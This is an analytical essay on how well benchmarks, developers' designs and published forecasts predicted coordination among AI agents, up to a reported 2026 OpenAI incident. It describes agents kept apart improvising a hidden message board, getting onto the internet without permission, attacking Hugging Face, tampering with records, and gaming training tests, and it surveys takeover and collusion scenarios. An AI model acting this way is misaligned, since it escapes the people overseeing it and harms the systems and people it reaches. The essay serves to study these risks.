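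The same o3 was among the worst models tested in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. In its experiment, ten copies of a model each held information the others needed for their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and each was told to maximise the group's revenue. Agents that always asked for what they needed and always answered requests would finish about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, o3-mini 50%, and o3 only 17%.

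To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3's agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they could ask for information and use it. When software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, they reached only 15%, because they withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. In the maze, an agent that doesn't share its squares also keeps itself from finishing. In this game, sending information didn't raise the sender's own score, and the instruction to help the group was apparently not enough to get o3's agents to share.

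Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and group performance was 0.16. Eight models are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that capability does not predict cooperation. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong trend in either direction. The big gap between o3 and o3-mini is better evidence, since it shows that the more capable of two models from the same company can be much less cooperative.

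Capability may also determine whether a group benefits from choosing its own roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared groups of eight agents with fixed roles to groups whose agents chose their own. Choosing roles raised the quality score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered that of GLM-5, an open-weight model, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina infers that self-organisation hurts performance below some threshold of capability. This inference rests on two models and fairly small differences in scores, which were assigned by another language model.

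The format made a bigger difference. In a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, agents that took turns and could see what earlier ones had finished scored 0.724. Agents that all chose at once scored 0.503 because they duplicated each other's roles, and agents with a central coordinator scored 0.640. A persistent message board works somewhat like the turn-taking format, since agents that arrive later can read what others have already done, even if nobody intended the board as a way to organise work.

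### How large a group can get

One early study did find a scaling trend for group size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. They then picked agents at random, showed each the current opinions of all the others, and asked it to choose again. Because the agents had no reason to prefer either opinion, the group could agree only if they tended to follow the majority.

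For most models, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion fitted the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the average opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to +1 when everyone holds the first, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If 60% of a group holds the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that opinion 55% of the time with β = 0.5, so the majority tends to shrink, and 77% of the time with β = 3, so it tends to grow. The change from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1. Full agreement requires a somewhat higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, because at lower values random changes of mind keep producing a few dissenters.

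In most models β fell as the group grew, which limits how large a group can be and still agree. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. The limit grew exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. A later re-analysis, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), puts the correlation at about 0.75 and attributes the limit to β falling when a model can no longer take in a long list of opinions properly.

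By late 2024, a forecaster could have read published evidence that the best models could reach agreement in groups of a thousand, which is close to the number of agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026. But this was hardly a forecast of the board, because agreeing on one of two options is a very small part of planning, and the experimenters had put the agents in contact with each other. There was also no obvious way to extend the curve relating group size to MMLU score. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had very different limits on group size despite similar scores.

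Agreement looked much less reliable when agents had to manage the process themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange messages in synchronised rounds to settle on a number. The agents had no preference about which number they chose. Even when none of them was trying to disrupt the process, they did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. They usually failed by running out of time rather than by settling on a bad value. De Marzo and colleagues' setup removed much of this difficulty by updating one agent's opinion at a time and showing that agent an up-to-date list.

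For teams doing actual work, Kim and colleagues found the best size to be small. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents out of a maximum of nine, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little after five. They also fitted a formula for the number of turns a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. Extrapolating to 1,200 agents gives about 550,000 turns for a single task. Kim and colleagues concluded that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning.

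The formula assumes a team that shares one budget. The agents in the July incident each brought their own, so every newcomer added computing power, and they didn't have to read everything. Anyone who treated the formula as a general law would have wrongly dismissed the idea of a group of 1,200. Dochkina found no loss of quality between 64 and 256 agents on simple tasks, perhaps because about 45% of the agents in the largest groups decided they weren't needed and didn't take part. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. That makes about eight the most efficient size, but a group can grow well beyond it if nobody monitors its spending.

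### What a forecaster could have known by July 2026

The experiments measured different things, and their results became public at different times. The timing matters because Anthropic's experiments, which include most of the clearest improvements between model generations, came out a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Measure | How it changed with more capable or newer models | Public from |
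|---|---|---|
| Largest group that can agree on an arbitrary choice (De Marzo and colleagues) | Rose steeply | September 2024 |
| Solving mazes in pairs (Davidson and colleagues) | Rose, with exceptions | November 2025 |
| Success of agents and teams on a given task (Kim and colleagues) | Rose roughly in a straight line | December 2025 |
| Advantage of a team over one agent (Kim and colleagues) | Fell once one agent did well | December 2025 |
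| Sharing information at no cost (*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*) | No clear trend | April 2026 |
| Proportion of work merged (Anthropic) | Rose | August 2026 |
| Working on shared code successfully (Anthropic) | Absent until Sonnet 5 | August 2026 |
| Detecting a partner that lies (Anthropic) | Rose fairly steadily | August 2026 |
| Combining private facts (Anthropic) | Low, then much higher with Mythos 5 | August 2026 |
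| Ending a conflict by truce (Anthropic) | Rose, often after a lockout | August 2026 |

In June 2026 a forecaster could have said with some confidence that teams set up by developers would do well on work that splits into parts and badly on work that doesn't. The forecaster could also have guessed from the same evidence that these teams would get better at both as models improved. From Kim and colleagues, they could reasonably have expected useful teams to stay small, which would have made a spontaneous group of hundreds look very unlikely.

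Dates were harder to predict because none of these studies plotted coordination against time, and most tested one batch of models once. A forecaster could have combined De Marzo and colleagues' curve with a forecast of exam scores, but the curve had already reached the top of the exam's scale. Repeating a single test, such as the hidden-profile task, on every new model from 2024 onwards would have been more useful, although the jump at Mythos 5 suggests that even this might have given little warning.

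The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents that have not been told about each other. In all but one of the pre-July studies in the table, the experimenters told the agents about their partners or showed them their partners' answers. The exception, Abrahamsson and colleagues' small test with a shared data store, did not require any agent to notice the others. In Anthropic's three-language experiment, the agents started out unaware of each other, then discovered their rivals, fought and often negotiated. Anthropic says it designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, so some people inside the company knew that agents could run into each other by accident before outsiders had any experiment that showed it.

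## What developers were building and training

In 2025, companies were openly building teams of AI agents, so forecasters did not have to infer them from scaling trends. Anthropic published the design of one that June, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all recently advertised for people who understood multi-agent systems. Some observers used this kind of evidence to forecast assigned coordination well. Whether it also predicted unprompted coordination depends on whether training models to work together also taught them to do so where nobody wanted them to.

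### The dispute of June 2025

Anthropic's research system followed instructions that people had written. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, so the engineers added rules to the prompt. The rules specified one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The lead agent usually started three to five subagents at once and waited for all of them to finish. It could not redirect them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with each other.

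On Anthropic's internal test, this team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's teams also used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Kim and colleagues later gave teams and single agents equal token budgets and found almost no average benefit from using a team. Anthropic had shown that a team is a good way to use a large number of tokens, which is a weaker claim than that agents benefit from working together.

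The day before Anthropic published its design, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them. Sending both subagents the full original request helps, but neither can see what the other is doing, so their styles may still clash.

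Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share their full histories, because short messages leave out too much. And every action involves unstated decisions, which conflict when agents act in parallel. Yan recommended a single agent working through the task in order, with another model condensing the agent's history if it got too long.

The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic's subagents only looked things up, so they could not overwrite each other's work, and Anthropic wrote that agents were "not yet great at coordinating" in real time. Reading the design persuaded Willison, who had been a sceptic until then. Yan was optimistic about the long run too. Nobody seemed to be making a dedicated effort to pass context between agents, but he expected the ability to "come for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people, which was a fairly pure forecast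 from scaling.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Ten weeks later, the research group Epoch AI published a different forecast. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, argued that developers would teach models to coordinate on purpose. They would not be surprised, they wrote, by major announcements of such models within a year or two. The argument rests on five premises:

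1. As tasks get longer, parallel work saves so much time, and improves results so much, that developers won't forgo it.
2. Enough tasks, above all in programming, are valuable enough to pay for the extra tokens.
3. Most economically important tasks split into parts that need little shared context.
4. Agents working in parallel will still have to communicate, so that they don't get in each other's way and can share what they learn.
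5. Training will replace hand-written roles, just as it replaced the old trick of telling a model to think step by step.

Only the first premise uses a scaling trend, which is in the length of tasks. Part of the reasoning is that an agent doing five subtasks in a row has to carry the record of the first four in its memory during the fifth, while five agents each carry only their own. The other premises are about economics, the structure of work and what developers would choose to do. Ho and Denain admitted that the third premise was an open question.

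The forecast includes a behaviour, a mechanism and a rough date, although nobody can give it a Brier score because "wouldn't be surprised" is not a probability.

### Training a model to delegate

On January 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model that could direct up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls. According to the company's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, nobody defined the subagents' roles in advance.

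The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a system in which only the orchestrator was trained, by reinforcement learning, while the subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. If all the agents had been learning at once, it would have been hard to tell which had contributed to a good result, because a correct final answer does not mean that every subagent did its part well.

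The main obstacle was what the team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an untrained orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone, and 30% of the time when it delegates, because it splits tasks badly. Reinforcement learning then favours working alone, and the orchestrator never gets the practice that would make it good at delegating. To prevent this, the team added two bonuses to the reward:

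r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, and r_parallel is a bonus for starting subagents. In the example, a delegation bonus of 0.3 raises the expected reward for delegating to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone. An orchestrator could collect that bonus by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on r_perf.

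The team also measured time in a way that favoured good teamwork. For each stage of a task, it counted the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, the orchestrator's one plus the longest subagent's 30. Dividing the subagents' 52 steps as evenly as possible would reduce the count to 19. The training tasks were hard to finish in sequence within the limits, although the prompts did not include instructions to delegate.

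| Test | One agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot AI's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, the swarm led a single agent by 17.8 points, but by only 3.5 points when the single agent could discard its history when it grew too long, a setup that scored 74.9%. The gain in speed is more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target score of 30% three times as fast as one agent, and a target of 70% four and a half times as fast. That fits Epoch AI's premise that parallelism is more valuable for more demanding work, though these speedups don't account for the total computation used.

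Ho and Denain were therefore right that developers would train models to coordinate, and right about when. But the need for this training is evidence against the idea that better models will work together without it. K2.5's orchestrator was built on a capable model, yet it drifted towards working alone until its developers rewarded it for delegating. Developers also still designed the coordination by hand, but through the reward and the choice of training tasks instead of the prompt.

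As Moonshot AI used more computing power for this training, accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose smoothly. Earlier forecasters had no such scaling curve for delegation. The curve only describes a model whose developers had decided to reward delegation, so it would have been of little use to anyone who didn't know about that decision.

Developers choose the number of agents even more directly. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the next version, K2.6, as using up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls. When the company released K2.6 on April 20, 2026, the maximum number of subagents had tripled in twelve weeks, but the advertised speedup was still 4.5 times.

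### Which work could be split

Epoch AI's third premise, that most valuable work splits easily, got a harder test in early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that there was no orchestrator. Each agent chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose again.

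The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel for three families of processor. Carlini thinks doing the work by hand would have cost far more, which supports the premise that some tasks are worth what the tokens cost.

The agents could easily split the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could take a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they were no more useful than one agent. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, so different agents ran into different bugs. Whether work can be split depends partly on the work itself and partly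 on how much effort someone puts into splitting it. In this case, the agents could divide the task only after a person stepped in and used a finished compiler to break it up.

Among these systems, the project also gives the strongest evidence that model capability mattered, because its scaffold was so simple. Carlini had used the project to test every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the kernel. Even Carlini, who was following this closely, "did not expect this to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026". The project included no comparison with a single agent, so the models may have improved more at programming than at teamwork.

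By April 2026 Cognition was selling multi-agent systems too, but it still let only one agent write code at a time. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that in the useful designs the other agents contribute advice. One of them reviews Devin's proposed changes and finds an average of two bugs in each, 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's history, which seems to conflict with the earlier principle of sharing full histories. Yan's explanation is that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a fresh reviewer can question mistakes in the user's instructions. Yan also thinks projects like the compiler are a poor guide to ordinary software, most of which lacks such a simple test of success.

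Cost gave Cognition a reason to build multi-agent systems, which Epoch AI had not expected. Ho and Denain had treated cost as the main obstacle to such systems. Use of Devin by Cognition's largest customers grew about eightfold in six months while the best models were getting more expensive. The company therefore tried having a cheap model do the work and consult an expensive one when it got stuck. The first cheap model was too weak to identify when it needed help.

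Cursor, which makes programming tools, did the reverse, using expensive models to plan and cheap ones to carry out the plan. It had swarms of AI agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. Every mix of models produced work of similar quality, but at very different costs. The swarm's design made a much bigger difference. With Grok 4.5, the new design reached 80% in four hours, while the old one got out of control and Cursor had to pause it before its second hour.

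### How little the agents talked

The premise that agents would need to communicate fits these products worst. K2.5's subagents worked in isolation and sent only their results to the orchestrator. Carlini's agents shared only their claims on tasks, their written notes and the code. Cognition did want its agents to communicate. Its manager agent split large jobs among child agents, and Cognition hoped that a child that discovered something important would message the manager, which could pass it on. Yan reports that this "doesn't happen by default", because models had never trained in environments that required it. Yan also calls looser networks, in which agents negotiate freely with each other, "mostly a distraction".

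Yan published this on April 22, 2026. Twenty days later, an OpenAI agent left a note for other agents it was not supposed to be able to reach.

The two facts are compatible, since Yan was writing about a different company's product. But Yan had spent at least ten months on the problem, and anyone who took this post as a guide would have given long odds against agents writing to each other unasked, let alone 1,200 of them by July. The post did contain a clue. If models fail to communicate because nobody has trained them to, then the place to look for unprompted communication is a company that has. (By August, Anthropic had deliberately given a group of agents the kind of forum that OpenAI's agents had improvised.)

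### From a collaboration tool to improvised channels

OpenAI trains its leading models to use a collaboration tool that lets a model start a small number of subagents, hand out work and exchange information. It enabled these features for only a fraction of its training samples, and in most of the others it intended agents to work alone.

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had collaborated anyway. According to OpenAI's technical report, this often began when an agent wrote a file to a shared system as a memory aid or to see how the system worked. Another agent found the file, inferred that it was not alone, and started using the same place to ask for help. OpenAI illustrates this with a web address containing a hidden message that gives the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. The agents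 on the German wiki were trading answers in much the same way.

OpenAI believes this began as generalisation from training with the collaboration tool. The models had learned there that working with other agents helps, and they kept doing it in settings where they had no tool for it. Training then reinforced the habit, which probably made the models more likely to think of a message board in the July test.

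OpenAI also measured the behaviour over one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A researcher who tracked only the overall rate would have missed that rise. No researcher was tracking either rate at the time. OpenAI measured them after the incident, with a monitor it had improved using what it then knew. The curve is evidence of what OpenAI could have seen in May and June if it had measured these rates then.

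The rise in serious communication during training is weaker evidence about its cause. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased during training. Serious communication could have risen because the models were becoming more collaborative, better at cheating in ways that made other agents useful, or more capable in general. The direct test would be to repeat the training without the collaboration tasks, keep everything else the same, and count the unauthorised messages. OpenAI has reported no such test, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt left the training incidents out of their investigation, so the company's explanation remains a belief.

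There are possible explanations besides the collaboration tool. The model that led the July attack did part of its training while an earlier message board was open, so it may have learned from the board itself. Training would still be the cause, but through an accident in OpenAI's infrastructure. Persistence may also have been enough. Cotra points out in her Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, that OpenAI had trained these agents to keep trying even when a task looked impossible. An agent that keeps trying will eventually try asking for help, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing will have learned that people leave each other notes.

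The messages that agents left for each other in AISI's test are a reason to take this seriously, because OpenAI's training cannot explain them. The agents ran mostly on an Anthropic model. This evidence isn't decisive, since Anthropic was also building multi-agent systems and its model may have had similar practice.

### The signs in May

OpenAI's records date the behaviour to May 8. During training that day, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using links it could not open. It tried to make the internal service that supplied its software fetch them. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent happened to write a file to the service, which showed that agents could do so.

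On May 12 another agent needed a file from a protein database but could not access it. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This is the first message OpenAI has identified. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether it could communicate this way and concluded "likely no".

The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login to the service, so they didn't have to break into anything. By May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from the board.

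Around this time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. This was about six weeks before the July board opened. OpenAI had a second chance to respond on June 27, when a security alert led staff to agents using the service as an improvised message board during the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the service broke down a week later, the leaders who handled the outage either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Axios reported the episode in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

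The May notes are easy to overrate in hindsight, since they were a handful of odd files at a company running millions of agents, and a request for a missing file does not look like the start of an attack. But they showed that isolated agents had already contacted each other, so after late May nobody at OpenAI needed a theory to predict that this would happen. It was still unclear how far the contact would go, and the notes were more useful for predicting that than any published benchmark.

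### Scaling or design

Developers' plans predicted assigned coordination better than scaling trends did. Job advertisements and products pointed to trained teams of agents by 2026, and Epoch AI interpreted them correctly. Forecasters still needed scaling trends, but only to estimate when a model would be good enough for a team of its copies to be worth running. Carlini's compiler needed Opus 4.6, and a better scaffold for Opus 4 would probably not have been enough. Neither kind of evidence helped much in predicting how large the teams would be, and the limits of 100 or 300 subagents are figures from product announcements.

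Unprompted coordination was much harder to predict from outside OpenAI, even for someone who paid attention to design. Ho and Denain had the right idea about training, but they wrote about agents that one company or user had put to work together, and looked ahead only to rival companies' agents meeting each other. They did not discuss isolated agents finding each other. OpenAI had not published the two design choices that mattered most in July, which were to run a service that all the agents could write to and to give models practice at collaborating when they would later have to work alone. An insider who considered these choices together with a test full of impossible tasks could have made a good forecast, but an outsider had perhaps one of these three pieces of information.

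How well design will predict the next case depends on whether OpenAI is right about the cause. If practice with a collaboration tool started the messages, unprompted coordination should vary between companies with the amount of such practice, and a forecaster should ask about training before looking at capability curves. If persistence and general ability are enough, unprompted coordination should appear in every sufficiently capable model that has a hard task and somewhere to write, including models that have never worked with another agent.

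## Written forecasts of coordination among AI systems

People outside OpenAI could not see its records, but they could read published forecasts about AI. Several well-known texts published between August 2021 and January 2026 describe AI systems working together. The best of them predicted that people would set up teams of AI systems, and got the timing roughly right. None predicted that agents kept apart would find each other by 2026. None gave a probability for either kind of coordination, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores.

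### Teams that people would set up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published the earliest of these texts, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way to 2026.

In the story, developers build "bureaucracies", systems that combine several model-driven parts with different jobs. For example, a user asks for a USB stick, and the main bureaucracy activates a smaller one that handles shopping. The bureaucracies of 2024 can be impressive but fail too often for people to rely on them. In 2025 developers lose interest in making models bigger. Instead, they run them for longer inside bureaucracies and try to train the bureaucracies to generalise. By 2026 AI assistants are doing profitable work.

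Real developers built similar systems at about the same time. Anthropic's orchestrator, which assigns searches to subagents, appeared in June 2025, and Moonshot AI released its trained orchestrator in January 2026. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says he kept asking what engineers would do next. Once a model could predict text, they would make it chat, then let it write notes to itself, and then have several agents call each other and check each other's work. Kokotajlo extrapolated trends in the size of models, but he predicted the bureaucracies by reasoning through these steps. He also thinks he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

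He was wrong about how useful agents would be developed. In the story, developers train a bureaucracy to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, in 2025, then use the same technology to build assistants. But an AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, and useful agents came later, from training on mathematics, coding and web research. Anyone who took success at Diplomacy as an early sign of teamwork would have expected useful agents much too soon.

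The closest the story comes to unprompted group behaviour is a passage on chatbot "class consciousness", in which chatbots come to share a view of themselves as having feelings and living under an unjust system. They develop this view because users like answers that express it and developers' training reinforces those answers. The chatbots don't contact each other, so the passage shouldn't count as a forecast of coordination.

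In April 2025, Kokotajlo returned to the method with four co-authors. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), they describe a fictional company called OpenBrain and state that their goal is predictive accuracy. In the scenario's late 2026, people who can "manage and quality-control teams of AIs" earn a great deal of money. In January 2027, each OpenBrain researcher in effect manages such a team. The next month, US officials take an interest in how thousands of copies of the company's best model could search for security flaws in parallel. For 2025 and 2026, the forecasters relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. They thought progress after 2026 might plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

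Teams of AI agents appeared when the scenario predicted or slightly earlier. By early 2026, Carlini already had 16 agents working on a compiler. Large groups of hacking agents also appeared early. Seven months before officials in the scenario start thinking about thousands of such agents, about 700 attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack anything.

*AI 2027* does consider what a model might do without permission. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that the new model might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped, but the scenario leaves open whether it would "want" to. The forecasters therefore separated capability from propensity, but they applied the distinction to a single model escaping. In the interview with Collier, early in 2026, Kokotajlo listed "really large bureaucracies with many agents working together" among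 the further transitions in *AI 2027*. OpenAI had such a bureaucracy about half a year later, without having intended to create it.

### What follows from cheap copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Three writers based arguments about groups of AI systems on this fact.

In the blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 somebody uses 10^30 operations to train a system that can do more or less any job a person can do remotely, and that running it takes 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computation would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google.

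Karnofsky's post assumes that AI systems will coordinate rather than forecasting it. He starts from the premise that "for some weird reason, humans consistently design AI systems" that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers who would win. He left the question of whether such systems would want to do this for later posts.

Some of Karnofsky's details were more accurate than his main scenario. In a footnote, he suggests that AI systems could communicate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. OpenAI's agents also used an ordinary service built for another purpose. In an appendix, he imagines AI systems finding security holes in their company's servers and faking signs of normal work, and the agents in July did break into OpenAI's systems and tamper with records. But Karnofsky's AI systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win, like a population before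 a revolution. The agents in July were much less capable, did not wait, and were trying to pass a test.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt extends trends in computing power, data and benchmark scores to forecast what a model could do in 2030, with a median and a range for the main quantities. The estimate of how much work copies of the model could do starts from GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and producing one token takes 3.5 × 10^11, so the same amount of computation could produce about 9 × 10^11 tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thinking, that is about 3,400 years of work.

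Steinhardt expected training budgets to grow about 33,000-fold by 2030. Under the Chinchilla law, the best model size grows with the square root of the budget, so the number of tokens the budget could process also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was four times larger than it should have been for its budget, and correcting for this gives 3,400 × 180 × 4, or about 2.5 million years of work. After allowing for a possible shortage of training data, Steinhardt settled on 1.8 million, with a 50% range from 400,000 to 10 million. For a budget as large as Karnofsky's, the same method gives about 18 million, so the two writers differ by a factor of more than ten.

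Both figures describe how many agents someone could run, which is only an upper limit on how many will work together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents by July 2026, and about 1,200 used the main message board. A better estimate of the number of copies would not have helped predict that fraction.

Steinhardt also expected copies of a model to learn from each other. Each copy would learn from its own users, and the developer would average the resulting changes to the model's weights (its internal parameters) and share the result with every copy. A million copies could gather 2,500 years of experience in a day. OpenAI's agents instead shared their discoveries by writing them down. But if OpenAI is right that training taught its models to look for other agents, every copy did get that habit through shared weights.

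In Steinhardt's forecast, the copies of the model do not organise themselves. They can speed up only tasks that people can split in advance into reliable pieces, or that have an automatic test of success. Hacking is one of Steinhardt's examples, since it is easy to check whether an attack works. These criteria were a good guide to where large numbers of agents would be effective, but Steinhardt was thinking of people misusing the model.

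Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, applied the copying argument to companies in January 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his complaint that people focus on how smart individual models will be and overlook the "collective advantages" of being digital, such as being easy to copy and merge. Patel asked what a company would be like if every worker and manager were an AI, and claimed that such companies would coordinate and improve in ways that human ones can't. His claim is conditional on human-level AI, so it has not been tested.

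### Warnings without dates

Other authors came closer to the July incident by describing groups of agents that behave in ways nobody wants. Hammond and colleagues complained in February 2025 that developers tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. They warned that agents acting together might acquire dangerous abilities or aims that no single agent has. One of their case studies is about agents that attack the agents overseeing them without being prompted to.

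People who forecast coordination among AI systems reasoned largely from game theory, starting from the agents' incentives. They also expected competition to push companies towards agents that act without a human in the loop, and widespread use to bring those agents into contact with each other.

Several items on Hammond and colleagues' list closely match what happened in July. The list includes swarm attacks, correlated failures among similar systems, and sudden transitions in a group's behaviour. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the message board filled up within hours. But the list contains 33 kinds of risk, including military conflict, extortion and hidden messages. Two of its main categories are agents failing to cooperate as people intend and agents cooperating against people's wishes, and almost any trouble among agents would fit one or the other. This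 breadth is useful in a research agenda, which is what they were writing, but it means that events could hardly have proved them wrong.

Christian Schroeder de Witt, one of the co-authors, developed the security side of the argument in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The paper warns of secret collusion and coordinated swarm attacks, and proposes a new field of research to deal with them.

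In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva gave the most specific warning about agents getting around controls. They wrote that interacting agents might learn to bypass the safeguards developers had placed on each of them, and might start colluding and deceiving people to reach their goals faster. They argued partly by analogy with ant colonies, which can do things no single ant can, and with the trading programs that reacted to each other and helped crash the US stock market for 15 minutes in 2010. They also cited an experiment in which groups of language models developed shared conventions without central coordination.

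The Cooperative AI Foundation funded that essay and also published Hammond and colleagues' report, so the essay doesn't independently confirm the report's warning. Boulanin and colleagues thought that evaluating these risks would require agents from different companies, and recommended secure sandboxes where such agents could interact. But the agents that caused the trouble a year later belonged to one company, and had found a way to communicate out of sandboxes meant to separate them.

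In January 2026, 22 researchers published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* in *Science*. According to *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), a post by one of them, they argued that combining language models with multi-agent systems could produce populations of agents that keep memories and identities, pursue shared objectives and adapt with little human oversight. This describes well what OpenAI's agents were doing six months later. But the researchers were worried about information warfare, in which somebody sends agents into online communities to fake a consensus. In that scenario, the operator assigns the coordination, even if the agents work out the details. The post acknowledges that the OpenAI incident was a security failure and had nothing to do with political influence.

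### The forecasts compared

| Text | Behaviour named | Assigned or unprompted | Mechanism | Date | Extent | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Models pass parts of a task to other models | Assigned | Engineers' next step after chatbots | 2022–2026 | Not given | Came true, roughly on time |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | AI systems unite against humanity | Unprompted, but assumed | Cheap copies | About 2036, as an illustration | Hundreds of millions | Not due |
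| Steinhardt, 2023 | Copies work in parallel and pool what they learn | Assigned | Trends in computing power; shared weights | 2030 | 1.8 million years of work | Not due |
| Patel, January 2025 | AI workers and managers run a company | Assigned | Copying and merging | After human-level AI | Whole companies | Untested |
| Hammond and colleagues, February 2025 | Collusion, swarm attacks, new group goals | Both | Incentives and network effects | "Soon" | Not given | Several occurred |
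| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | People manage teams; copies could hunt for security flaws | Assigned, up to early 2027 | Straight-line trends | Late 2026 to February 2027 | Thousands of copies | Teams on time, large groups early |
| SIPRI, 2025 | Agents collude and bypass safeguards | Unprompted | Emergence, by analogy | None | "At scale" | Occurred, within one company |
| *Science* paper, January 2026 | Swarms fake public consensus | Assigned | Models combined with multi-agent systems | None | Populations of agents | Similar coordination, for another purpose |

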